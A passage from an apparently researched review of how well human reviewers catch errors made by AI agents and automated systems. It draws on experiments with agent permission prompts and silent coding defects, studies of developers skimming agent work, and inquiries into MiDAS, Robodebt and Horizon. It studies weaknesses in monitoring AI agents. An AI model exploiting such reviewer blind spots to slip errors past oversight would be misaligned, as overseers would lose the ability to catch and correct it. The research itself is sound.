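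The researchers examined where the reviews went wrong. In 23 cases, the extra checking was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own work. In 40 cases, participants tested something relevant to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. In 5 of those 35 cases, participants overlooked what the evidence meant, and in 4 others they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Participants fixed two further defects by inspecting the code or checking it in other ways.

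Nearly all of these reviews would appear diligent in an audit trail that records only whether the reviewer ran a test. Beginning programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Catch rates for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose.

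Unlike Anthropic's testers, these participants improved over the session. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They had seen their results in between, and one said that an unexpected failure had made them look for traps. Practice may also have helped. The two results need not conflict, because a few tasks of several minutes each are less monotonous than dozens of permission prompts.

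A visible failure may also briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visibly broken program, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second group had only six people. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

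### Changing the wrong outputs

Reviewers can also intervene often without improving the results. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. For each of 20 pupils, participants saw a short profile and a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

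The second group adjusted 63% of the recommendations rather than simply approving them all. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, slightly more than the 17.4 in the group that could change nothing, so their review did not improve accuracy. They were still more confident in their predictions than that group was.

The participants adjusted 64% of the recommendations with smaller errors but only 60% of those that were off by at least 26 percentiles. When they did adjust the worst recommendations, they also changed them by less. This weakens the case for accepting a little extra noise from human review in the hope that people will stop the worst errors.

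This may be because the participants saw the same facts about each pupil as the model did. The model makes a large error when a pupil did much better or worse than those facts suggest, and the profile would not reveal that. The participants also received no feedback on whether their changes had helped. An accounts clerk who sees only the AI's fields is in much the same position.

In the European Commission Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 reviewers who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each reviewer saw twelve pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the reviewers' pay depended on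 how an applicant they had chosen had performed.

About a third of the participants decided alone. The others received recommendations from one of two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI considered gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" AI ignored both. The researchers told these participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

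The warning did not make participants less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. They followed neither very closely, choosing the applicant an AI clearly preferred only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

The AI's influence was weak, but it changed the overall pattern of choices because it went in the same direction every time. Participants without an AI favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. Participants' own preferences still affected their choices with either AI.

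The experiment does not give a catch rate, because no single recommendation was simply wrong. The generic AI predicted applicants' performance more accurately than the fair one in the researchers' tests, and most participants would have earned more by following whichever AI they had. Resisting discrimination could therefore cost them money, as it might in a bank that rewards staff for profitable loans. In interviews with 13 participants afterwards, people said they represented their employer's perspective, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

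EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The results support the first claim better than the second, because the study did not compare the reviewers with an AI deciding alone. For gender discrimination, the choice of AI mattered more than the warning given to its overseers.

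### People and AI together, on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compares people working with an AI to people alone and to the AI alone, using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

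On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). The loss was concentrated in decisions between fixed options, which include most approvals. The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

In one of these experiments, people working alone detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. In the same experiment's bird classification task, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review adds the least on tasks where the AI most outperforms the reviewer.

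Those experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated the work in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026) with experiments on generative AI, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). This shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and the estimate uses only 171 results because most experiments did not test the AI alone. People and AI did better together when they divided the work, though this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

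AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. They acknowledge that the agents may have missed studies or misread designs. The experiments also varied so much that the average is a poor forecast for any particular company.

Both analyses measure average performance, not whether reviewers catch errors. An average can give a misspelt address the same weight as a payment to a fraudster. A company might reasonably keep a reviewer who introduces a few small errors but stops the ruinous ones. It would need evidence that its reviewers do this, since Sele and Chugunova's participants did not.

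Participants may also catch fewer errors in experiments than they would at work because they have less interest in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without such evidence used specialists on tasks that suited their expertise, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers also benefited less from AI than other participants did. These findings are a good reason not to apply a catch rate from online workers directly to an accounts department. They do not show that specialists catch most errors, and specialists at work face large volumes and rare errors, conditions that most of these experiments lacked.

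### Errors that come back

Nearly all of these experiments test isolated errors. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each participant two silent defects, in different programs and with different causes. Reviewers in both studies could correct individual cases but had no chance to trace many cases to one fault.

Beck and colleagues came somewhat closer. The AI's first three suggestions were all wrong for half of their participants and all right for the others. Those who began with three errors were no better at catching later ones. However, the errors came from different tables rather than from one fault, and participants who missed the first three would have had no reason to become suspicious.

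In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, the generic AI's preference for men affected its recommendations throughout. The researchers told participants about this fault in advance, so the experiment tested whether people would resist a fault they knew about, not whether they would notice it on their own.

A catch rate from such experiments is therefore a poor guide to whether a reviewer will catch a recurring error. Suppose one reviewer sees 20 affected cases. If Anthropic's 13.6% catch rate applies independently to each case, the reviewer has a 95% chance of catching the error at least once. If some reviewers always recognise the error and the rest never do, the chance is still only 13.6%. The result fits both possibilities because each tester had only one opportunity to catch the error.

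Dissanayake and colleagues' results also do not show whether someone who overlooks an error once, such as a wrong refund, will overlook the same error every time. Sixteen of their participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, so catching errors was not simply a fixed trait. But the second defect was always a new one, so the study did not test whether people repeatedly miss the same error.

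These experiments also don't test what happens after a reviewer catches an error. Participants worked alone for a session, so they couldn't compare corrections with colleagues. A clerk who corrects the same supplier's tax three times might mention it to a coworker or might just keep correcting it. To find out which, researchers would have to spread one fault across several reviewers and many days, then record both how many cases the reviewers corrected and when someone first reported the pattern.

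## Studies of human review in working organisations

Most of those experiments gave people prepared cases for a single session. Other researchers have studied trained staff deciding real cases, where a mistake can leave a child in danger or keep a defendant in jail. These studies show how people treat an automated system in their ordinary work, but the researchers seldom know which of its outputs were wrong. Research on a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania is an exception, because a software fault produced wrong risk scores that researchers could later recalculate.

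### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Call workers at Allegheny County's hotline decide whether the county should investigate reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county began giving these workers risk scores from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses records of families' contact with welfare, criminal justice and health services. The model estimates how likely the county is to place a child in foster care and how likely someone is to report the child again, then converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20. The worker sees the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's foster-care score is 18 or more, the tool marks the investigation as "mandatory", but a worker can decline it with a supervisor's approval.

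*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that when the tool looked up a family's records, the database sometimes returned a zero for information that the county held. A family with several earlier reports could therefore be scored as if it had none. The researchers reran the model on recalculated inputs and compared the results with the scores that workers had seen. The two scores were usually the same or close, but some differed by more than 12 points.

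The study covers decisions up to December 2017. The researchers excluded calls that had no score and calls on which the workers had no decision to make, for example because the law required an investigation, which left 11,802 cases. If the workers had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated the same share of cases at each score, whether the score was right or wrong.

| Cases | Share that staff investigated |
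|---|---|
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was not too low | about 30% |
| Marked "mandatory", all cases | 66% |
| Marked "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |

The workers were clearly responding to something besides the displayed score. When a family's recalculated score called for a mandatory investigation, they investigated at about the same rate whether the screen showed the correct flag or a far lower number.

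The workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. The 66% for all flagged cases includes the mistaken flags, so the gap between correct and mistaken flags was somewhat wider than nine points, but they still investigated most of the families that the tool flagged by mistake. Below the highest band of scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers investigated less when the score was too high. Some of these investigations may have been right anyway, because a caller can describe something that is not in any record.

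Investigators' findings support the workers' judgement about the scores that were too low. Among the families it investigated in the 11 to 15 band, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for these results but could not test them. The workers heard the call and could open the county's records themselves, so the fault did not affect their information. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and people hired later might do worse. The tool also gave them only a number, and an explanation listing the inputs might have persuaded them that they did not need to open the records.

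These conditions made the workers close to an independent control, although they may have corrected wrong scores without knowing that any were wrong. Suppose a worker hears a serious allegation, finds five earlier reports in the records and sees a score of 12. The worker can open an investigation, assume that the tool weighs family history differently, and take the next call. De-Arteaga and colleagues say only that the fault "was discovered" some time after the tool went into use, without crediting the workers. They think workers might have found it if the tool had displayed its inputs, since a zero would have looked odd beside a thick file. Displaying the inputs could also have kept workers from opening the file.

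The hotline staff corrected many cases, but there is no evidence that they found the underlying fault. A manager who looked only at the decisions might have seen nothing unusual, because the staff's corrections hid some of the damage.

The recalculated scores are an imperfect standard because they are still predictions and because the county's records changed as cases developed. For example, an investigator might identify a different person as the abuser, which would change the recalculated score. Some scores may therefore look too low because of facts that nobody knew at the time of the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect this to matter less than the false zeros.

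Among families whose recalculated score called for a mandatory investigation, the share that staff investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. This rise is hard to explain by the scores alone, because staff investigated these families about equally often when the screen showed a low score. Perhaps the tool's arrival led staff to look at family histories more carefully in general. A later experiment found some evidence of such an effect.

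### A score that changed the discussion

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday, teams of about five social workers discussed new reports and decided which families to investigate. The researchers randomly chose the families for which a team could look up a risk score. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

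The researchers measured the results with hospital records, which did not depend on what the child-protection agency did or noticed. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The trial found no significant change in foster-care placements or repeat reports, but it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in placements.

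The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate went on to suffer less harm than the corresponding children in the control group. The teams were not obeying the score, since they investigated about 30% of reports with or without it and were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children when they could see the score.

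Notes from the meetings suggest how this happened. Teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. The score summarised the family's history but did not account for the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together the history and left them more time to consider the current situation in light of it. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

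The law did not allow a trial of the algorithm working alone, so Grimon and Mills calculated what might have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They favoured the algorithm by assuming that children whom only the workers would have investigated would have been just as well off without a visit. Even so, under realistic assumptions, the teams with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. The algorithm alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did.

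This is the best evidence so far that trained staff can improve real decisions by combining a score with their own knowledge. It does not show that they catch wrong scores, because the researchers did not know which scores were wrong. A team that discusses a family's history because of a score could still be misled if the score were based on a false history.

### Two scores for the same applicant

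A score can also differ for reasons unrelated to the person. If a company trains the same kind of model on two years of data instead of one, some people's scores will change. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether such arbitrary differences affect real decisions at a selective American university.

Researchers trained two models to predict admission, using the same method but data from different past years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but their scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, differed for 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. No applicant received a score from a model that the researchers knew to be worse.

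Where the models disagreed, showing admissions officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effect did not grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened. The officers' decisions therefore reflected little of the arbitrary variation in the scores.

The result is only partly reassuring, because few applicants get in. When the models disagreed and the university saw the lower score, it admitted about 4% of applicants. The study rules out only effects larger than about one percentage point, so showing the university the higher score could still have raised an applicant's chance of admission by around a quarter, from about 4% to 5%.

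Lee and colleagues also could not tell why the effect was so small. The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it but ignored small differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where to focus, not as a recommendation, and officers also had essays and reference letters to read. An officer who never looks at the score avoids its errors but gets no benefit from it. The researchers say the result does not show that the officers performed the oversight that policies assume.

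### Judges who override

Some American judges see a risk score before they set bail or pass sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on tools that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. They found that judges often override these tools and that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on decisions.

The first randomised field trial in this area tested a tool that makes recommendations to a court, and covered 1,891 cases. The court followed the recommendations 70% of the time when it had them. Having them made no significant difference to how often it released someone who went on to offend, or was too strict with someone who would not have. According to Grimon and Mills, the trial evaluated only one judge, so it cannot show how judges vary.

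Human reviewers vary a good deal in how well they override algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges who had information that the algorithm lacked. Some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges that the algorithm did not fully take into account. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, although such an address does little to predict how a defendant will behave.

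Reviewers can also treat people unequally when they override a tool. In Virginia, judges who departed from a sentencing tool's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. Lee and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often on Black defendants than on comparable white ones.

A study in Maryland came closer to testing whether judges catch errors, because people had miscalculated some of the recommended sentences. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. The hotline workers did better with scores that were too low. Reviewers may be quicker to correct errors in the direction they or their employers already worry about.

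Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance and should ease fears of automation bias. Frequent overrides show that judges are not approving every recommendation, but the override rate does not measure how many wrong recommendations they accept. The Virginia study in the review is better evidence against growing deference, because the scores' influence on sentences declined over time.

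### Developers and their agents

Software developers increasingly review work that an AI agent has already done, a task closer to approving an invoice than to setting bail. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about how they supervise these agents at work.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. Some listed files it must never delete, and many planned the work with it or divided a large job into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because the small tasks finished quickly. They spent most of their effort reviewing the finished code.

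The developers took shortcuts when they reviewed the agent's work. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. Many skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. They tended to trust the agent when a task involved unfamiliar technology, although this was where they were least able to notice a mistake. One developer reviewed every line of a feature written in a programming language they had learned only in the past month, decided that the lines "looked legit", and released the feature.

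Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI models often make the same mistakes.

Rejecting the agent's work also created more work, because the agent might change other parts of the code when a developer asked for a correction, and the developer then had to review everything again. The extra effort may discourage corrections, as it did in the experiment with emissions tables, though the interviews did not measure this.

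Some review was careful. One developer read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, because colleagues would rely on the developer's understanding of it to make decisions. Others let the agent work freely on prototypes that nobody would depend on. This is a sensible way to divide limited time, as long as the prototypes are not later put into real use.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so people who hand over longer jobs may work differently. Dhanorkar and colleagues relied on what the developers said about their own reviews and did not count the errors the developers missed, so the study is useful for showing which shortcuts exist but not how much harm they do.

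### Decisions without an answer key

A judge who jails a defendant prevents anyone from learning whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A lender has the same problem because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Staff on the Allegheny hotline could identify a need for services only in the families they investigated, so the county's own records cannot show how many families in need it never visited. The hospital records in Colorado were valuable partly because they covered children from both investigated and uninvestigated families.

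Researchers can sometimes work around the problem. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, lenient and strict judges receive similar defendants. The lenient judges release some people whom the strict ones would have jailed, and researchers can see what those people do. The method still leaves out defendants whom every judge would jail.

Even when the outcome is known, it may not show whether the decision was right. A judge may impose a long sentence to punish or to deter others, rather than because the defendant is likely to reoffend. Counting that sentence as a wrong prediction would fault the judge for pursuing a different goal. University admissions have no single right answer, so Lee and colleagues measured only whether the score changed the decision.

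Cases also reach different reviewers and tools for reasons that affect the results. The Allegheny fault affected families whose records contained data that could be lost, and these families may have differed from others in ways that the workers could hear on the phone. Courts that adopt a risk tool may change their policies at the same time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in jailing and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

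Accounts payable is easier to study in this respect because a researcher can usually establish the right tax figure from the original invoice, even if the clerk approved the wrong one. None of the workplace studies described here took advantage of this.

### Why the hotline looks different from the laboratory

Some of these findings closely match the experiments. Judges often overrode a tool but did not make fewer mistakes overall, as Sele and Chugunova also found. The developers relied on tests that resemble the generic checks that failed to expose silent defects.

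The hotline workers departed from the score more often when it was too low, whereas Sele and Chugunova's participants were slightly less likely to adjust the worst recommendations.

The findings may conflict partly because the studies measured different things. In laboratory experiments, researchers count how many known errors people catch. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared how often staff investigated different groups of families. Among the families whose scores were too low and whom staff did not investigate, no one knows how many needed a visit. The figure of almost 60% is therefore not the share of errors that staff caught, and it is not comparable with the laboratory figures.

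Training and high stakes may improve human review, but they are not enough to make it reliable. Judges are highly trained and their decisions have serious consequences, yet some made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm. Experienced developers also skimmed code they were about to release.

Reviewers' access to separate information explains more. The hotline workers heard the caller and could open the records, and the Colorado teams knew about the new allegation, while Sele and Chugunova's participants had no such extra facts. But information alone is not enough either. In the emissions experiment, most participants missed the hardest errors even with the source table and the rules on the screen.

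The kind of task may matter as much. A hotline worker has to decide what to do about a family, and the score is one piece of evidence. A worker who forms an opinion from the call and the records can correct a wrong score without realising it was wrong. Anthropic's testers only had to allow or reject what the AI proposed. Opening an investigation was also routine for hotline staff, who investigated about 45% of cases, whereas each tester had only one dangerous command to reject among dozens of harmless ones.

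These results best fit the explanation that reviewers do better when they have separate information and make their own decision, but no study has varied the two factors together. If this explanation is right, two clerks with the same training could perform very differently. A clerk who works out the tax from the PDF before looking at the AI's figure is like the hotline worker. One who opens a completed entry and clicks "approve" is more like the tester, even if the PDF is easy to open.

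### Reviewers who use the same system for months

People may treat an AI differently after a year than on the first day. They can learn its weaknesses, stop checking it, or grow tired of it and ignore it. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) checked whether randomised trials take this into account. They found 274 trials published from 2023 to mid-2026, of which only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or persisted after people lost access to the tool. Only 68 of the 274 took place in real working conditions. An AI tool searched for and screened the trials, and one person checked the results. Some trials may therefore be missing, but a few more would be unlikely to change the pattern.

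Wang and Baiocchi separate several effects that an ordinary trial mixes together. Suppose that after six months a company measures how often its clerks record an invoice correctly, and the clerks differ in their experience of the AI.

| Clerks' experience of the AI | Invoices recorded correctly |
|---|---|
| Never used it | 80% |
| Using it today for the first time | 90% |
| Used it throughout | 84% |
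| Used it until yesterday, working without it today | 75% |

The immediate effect is the gain from using the AI for the first time, here 90 − 80 = 10 percentage points. The habituation effect is the change from having used it for six months, here 84 − 90 = −6 points. The total effect after six months is the sum of the two, 4 points. The skilling effect compares clerks who have just lost the AI with those who never had it, here 75 − 80 = −5 points. A negative skilling effect means that clerks have become worse at working without the AI, as Bainbridge feared for machine operators.

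Many companies would test the AI by switching it on for a random half of each clerk's invoices. Each clerk would then get used to the AI only about half as much as in normal operation. If the habituation and skilling effects build up in proportion to use, clerks will be right on 87% of the invoices with the AI and 77.5% of those without it. The trial would show a gain of 9.5 points, more than twice the true long-term gain of 4.

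Wang and Baiocchi propose a different design, in which some reviewers use the tool throughout, some never use it, and others start or stop at staggered dates. This lets researchers estimate each effect separately, but each comparison uses only some of the reviewers, so the design needs many of them and a company with six clerks could not run it.

The Colorado trial had some of the weaknesses of case-by-case assignment, because the same workers handled families with and without scores. Grimon and Mills looked for changes over time and found similar benefits in the first three quarters of the trial but none in the last. They had less time to follow the last group of children in hospital records, and the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the workers' behaviour changed.

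Repeated use matters even more when an error recurs, because the reviewer keeps meeting the same fault as well as the same system. The Allegheny hotline offered a rare chance to observe this, but De-Arteaga and colleagues combined the cases from the whole period. Their results therefore do not show whether workers who had already seen several strangely low scores looked harder at the next one, or mentioned the scores to anyone.

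## Inquiries into errors that were repeated across many cases

Courts, auditors and public inquiries can demand emails, logs and testimony covering several years, so they can sometimes establish whether staff who kept seeing the same fault told anyone. Their records describe how a fault repeatedly got past the same checks and what finally stopped it.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. When an employer's wage records did not fit a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If no answer came within 10 days, or 14 days for people who used paper, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers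 led to the same result, even if the claimant also wrote that any false information was unintentional. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, and the agency could take the money from tax refunds and wages.

MiDAS could not determine whether anyone had meant to mislead the agency. It applied one rule that treated a failure to reply as fraud, so it made the same kind of error whenever an honest person did not reply.

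A second recurring error came from averaging wages. Employers often reported one figure for a three-month quarter, and the agency spread it evenly over the weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other eight, the agency's method would show wages of $500 in all 13 weeks, as if the person had worked while claiming. Checking the quarterly total against the employer's books would not reveal the error, because the total is correct.

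In a later lawsuit settlement, the state agreed to review the fraud findings. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for the 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
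| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of only some of the cases had found 93% of them wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

The share of findings that the state reversed was about half as large when the findings had gone to an investigator. We can't tell from this how many errors the investigators caught, because the state reviewed only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty. Suppose 1,000 flagged cases reach investigators and 850 of the flags are wrong, the same share as in the table's first row. If the investigators clear 732 of those 850 people and nobody else, 118 wrong penalties and 150 right ones remain. About 44% of the penalties are then wrong, although the investigators caught 86% of the errors. The percentage of wrong penalties would be the same if only 44% of the flags had been wrong and the investigators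 had cleared nobody.

The reasons for the reversals suggest that investigators missed many errors because they followed the agency's own rules. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report, covers 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed for this purpose. An investigator who carefully applied the averaging rule to the wage records would have confirmed the wrong answer. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and got new information.

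A reversal did not always mean the claimant was entitled to the money. The agency reversed the averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. Most people whose findings the agency reversed in the final review had been overpaid but had not intended fraud.

The court record also gives reason to be cautious about claims that a human was involved. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, staff who decided cases themselves used the same decision rules as the program. An examiner opened the case of Patti Jo Cahoo, who did not answer the questionnaire. More than a year later, the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. In another claimant's case, the agency's witness thought an examiner had made the findings, but the system's log marked each change of status "batch", meaning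 that the step was automatic. The changes came seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. These details come from a ruling on whether the lawsuit could continue, not from a trial.

A consulting firm had advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions and leave examiners to make them. Under its proposal, examiners would need a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the system. The firm also wanted to end a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because doing so seemed too harsh on claimants. Examiners working under those conditions would have had good reasons to agree with the system.

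Appeals did little to reveal the pattern. Only 4,955 of the fraud findings, or about 7%, had gone through an appeal. The district court noted that many claimants learned of the finding after the appeal deadline because of notification errors. In 2023 an appeals court viewed the process more favourably for the four remaining plaintiffs. Its opinion, FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, points out that they had received notices and could have appealed at several levels before they lost any money. The court granted two agency supervisors immunity without deciding whether the notices were lawful.

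The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, after almost two years. According to the same opinion, federal officials and the state's auditor general later criticised the system. Bridge Michigan credits a claimants' advocate, Steve Gray, with exposing its flaws. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records in which newspaper reporters found signs of another fault, a problem with importing data that left MiDAS without information it needed.

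*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024. Michigan now uses AI to process applications for food aid. A law professor warns in Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) that reviewers need to know the system's limits so they do not defer to it too much.

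### Robodebt and the tribunals

The Australian government made the same averaging mistake on a larger scale. Between July 2015 and November 2019, its Robodebt scheme took welfare recipients' earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over two-week periods, and compared the results with the earnings people had reported. A student who earned A$13,000 over the summer and nothing for the rest of the year could appear to have earned A$500 every two weeks. If the student could not explain the difference, the system raised a debt.

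The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) concluded that ministers and senior officials should have seen the problem, because many people on benefits have irregular work. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) notes that the scheme kept the same calculation but changed the information that went into it. When the government removed the officers, it also removed the step that could replace an average with what someone had actually earned.

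People could still challenge their debts before a tribunal that was independent of the department and could set debts aside, and many won. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) counts 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. In March 2017, a tribunal member ruled that the method itself was unlawful. The department found no grounds to challenge that ruling, did not mention it to the tribunal in later cases, and kept using averaging.

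The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, but if the department had appealed one, the second-level decision would usually have been public. In May 2018 someone recommended against challenging a decision because that would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The royal commission that later investigated the scheme found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and was shielded from bad publicity, according to the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

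The rulings also did not reach some of the people who needed them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a tribunal's finding that the debts could not be legally enforced. Kyrou adds that nobody told the head of the department about the adverse decisions.

The tribunal was therefore an effective check on some individual debts but did almost nothing to fix the fault that produced them. It made 431 decisions, about one for every thousand people affected. Each successful appeal cancelled or reduced one person's debt, but nobody with the power to stop the averaging had to respond to the pattern across the decisions.

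The fault was also fairly easy to detect. In-house lawyers had warned in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the royal commission's finding that the proposal put to the Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. More reviewers would have helped little if they had reported to the same officials.

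Judges have differed on what those officials knew. In 2021 the court saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission later made thousands more documents public, and claimants used them to allege that officials had known it was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent. The government settled before that claim went to trial, and in June 2026 the court approved up to A$548.5 million on top of an earlier A$112 million.

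The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the lawyers, the tribunal, the ombudsman and the privacy regulator as checks that did not or could not stop the scheme. Legislation has since replaced the tribunal with a new one, which must publish decisions with important legal or policy implications, must tell ministers about systemic problems, and can compel a department to attend. Kyrou believes that a tribunal with these duties and powers would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017, but acknowledges that a department could still avoid a ruling from the new tribunal's senior panel by offering to settle.

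### Branch accounts at the Post Office

Someone accused of a Robodebt could look for old payslips to dispute it, but the subpostmasters who ran Britain's local post offices often had no comparable records. Their branches used Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that recorded transactions and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If a count showed less, the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting.

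The Post Office sent auditors to count the cash and compare it with Horizon's figure. Only the cash count was independent of Horizon, although the comparison looked like a reconciliation with outside evidence. If Horizon had recorded too much money coming in, even a careful auditor would find a shortfall that did not exist.

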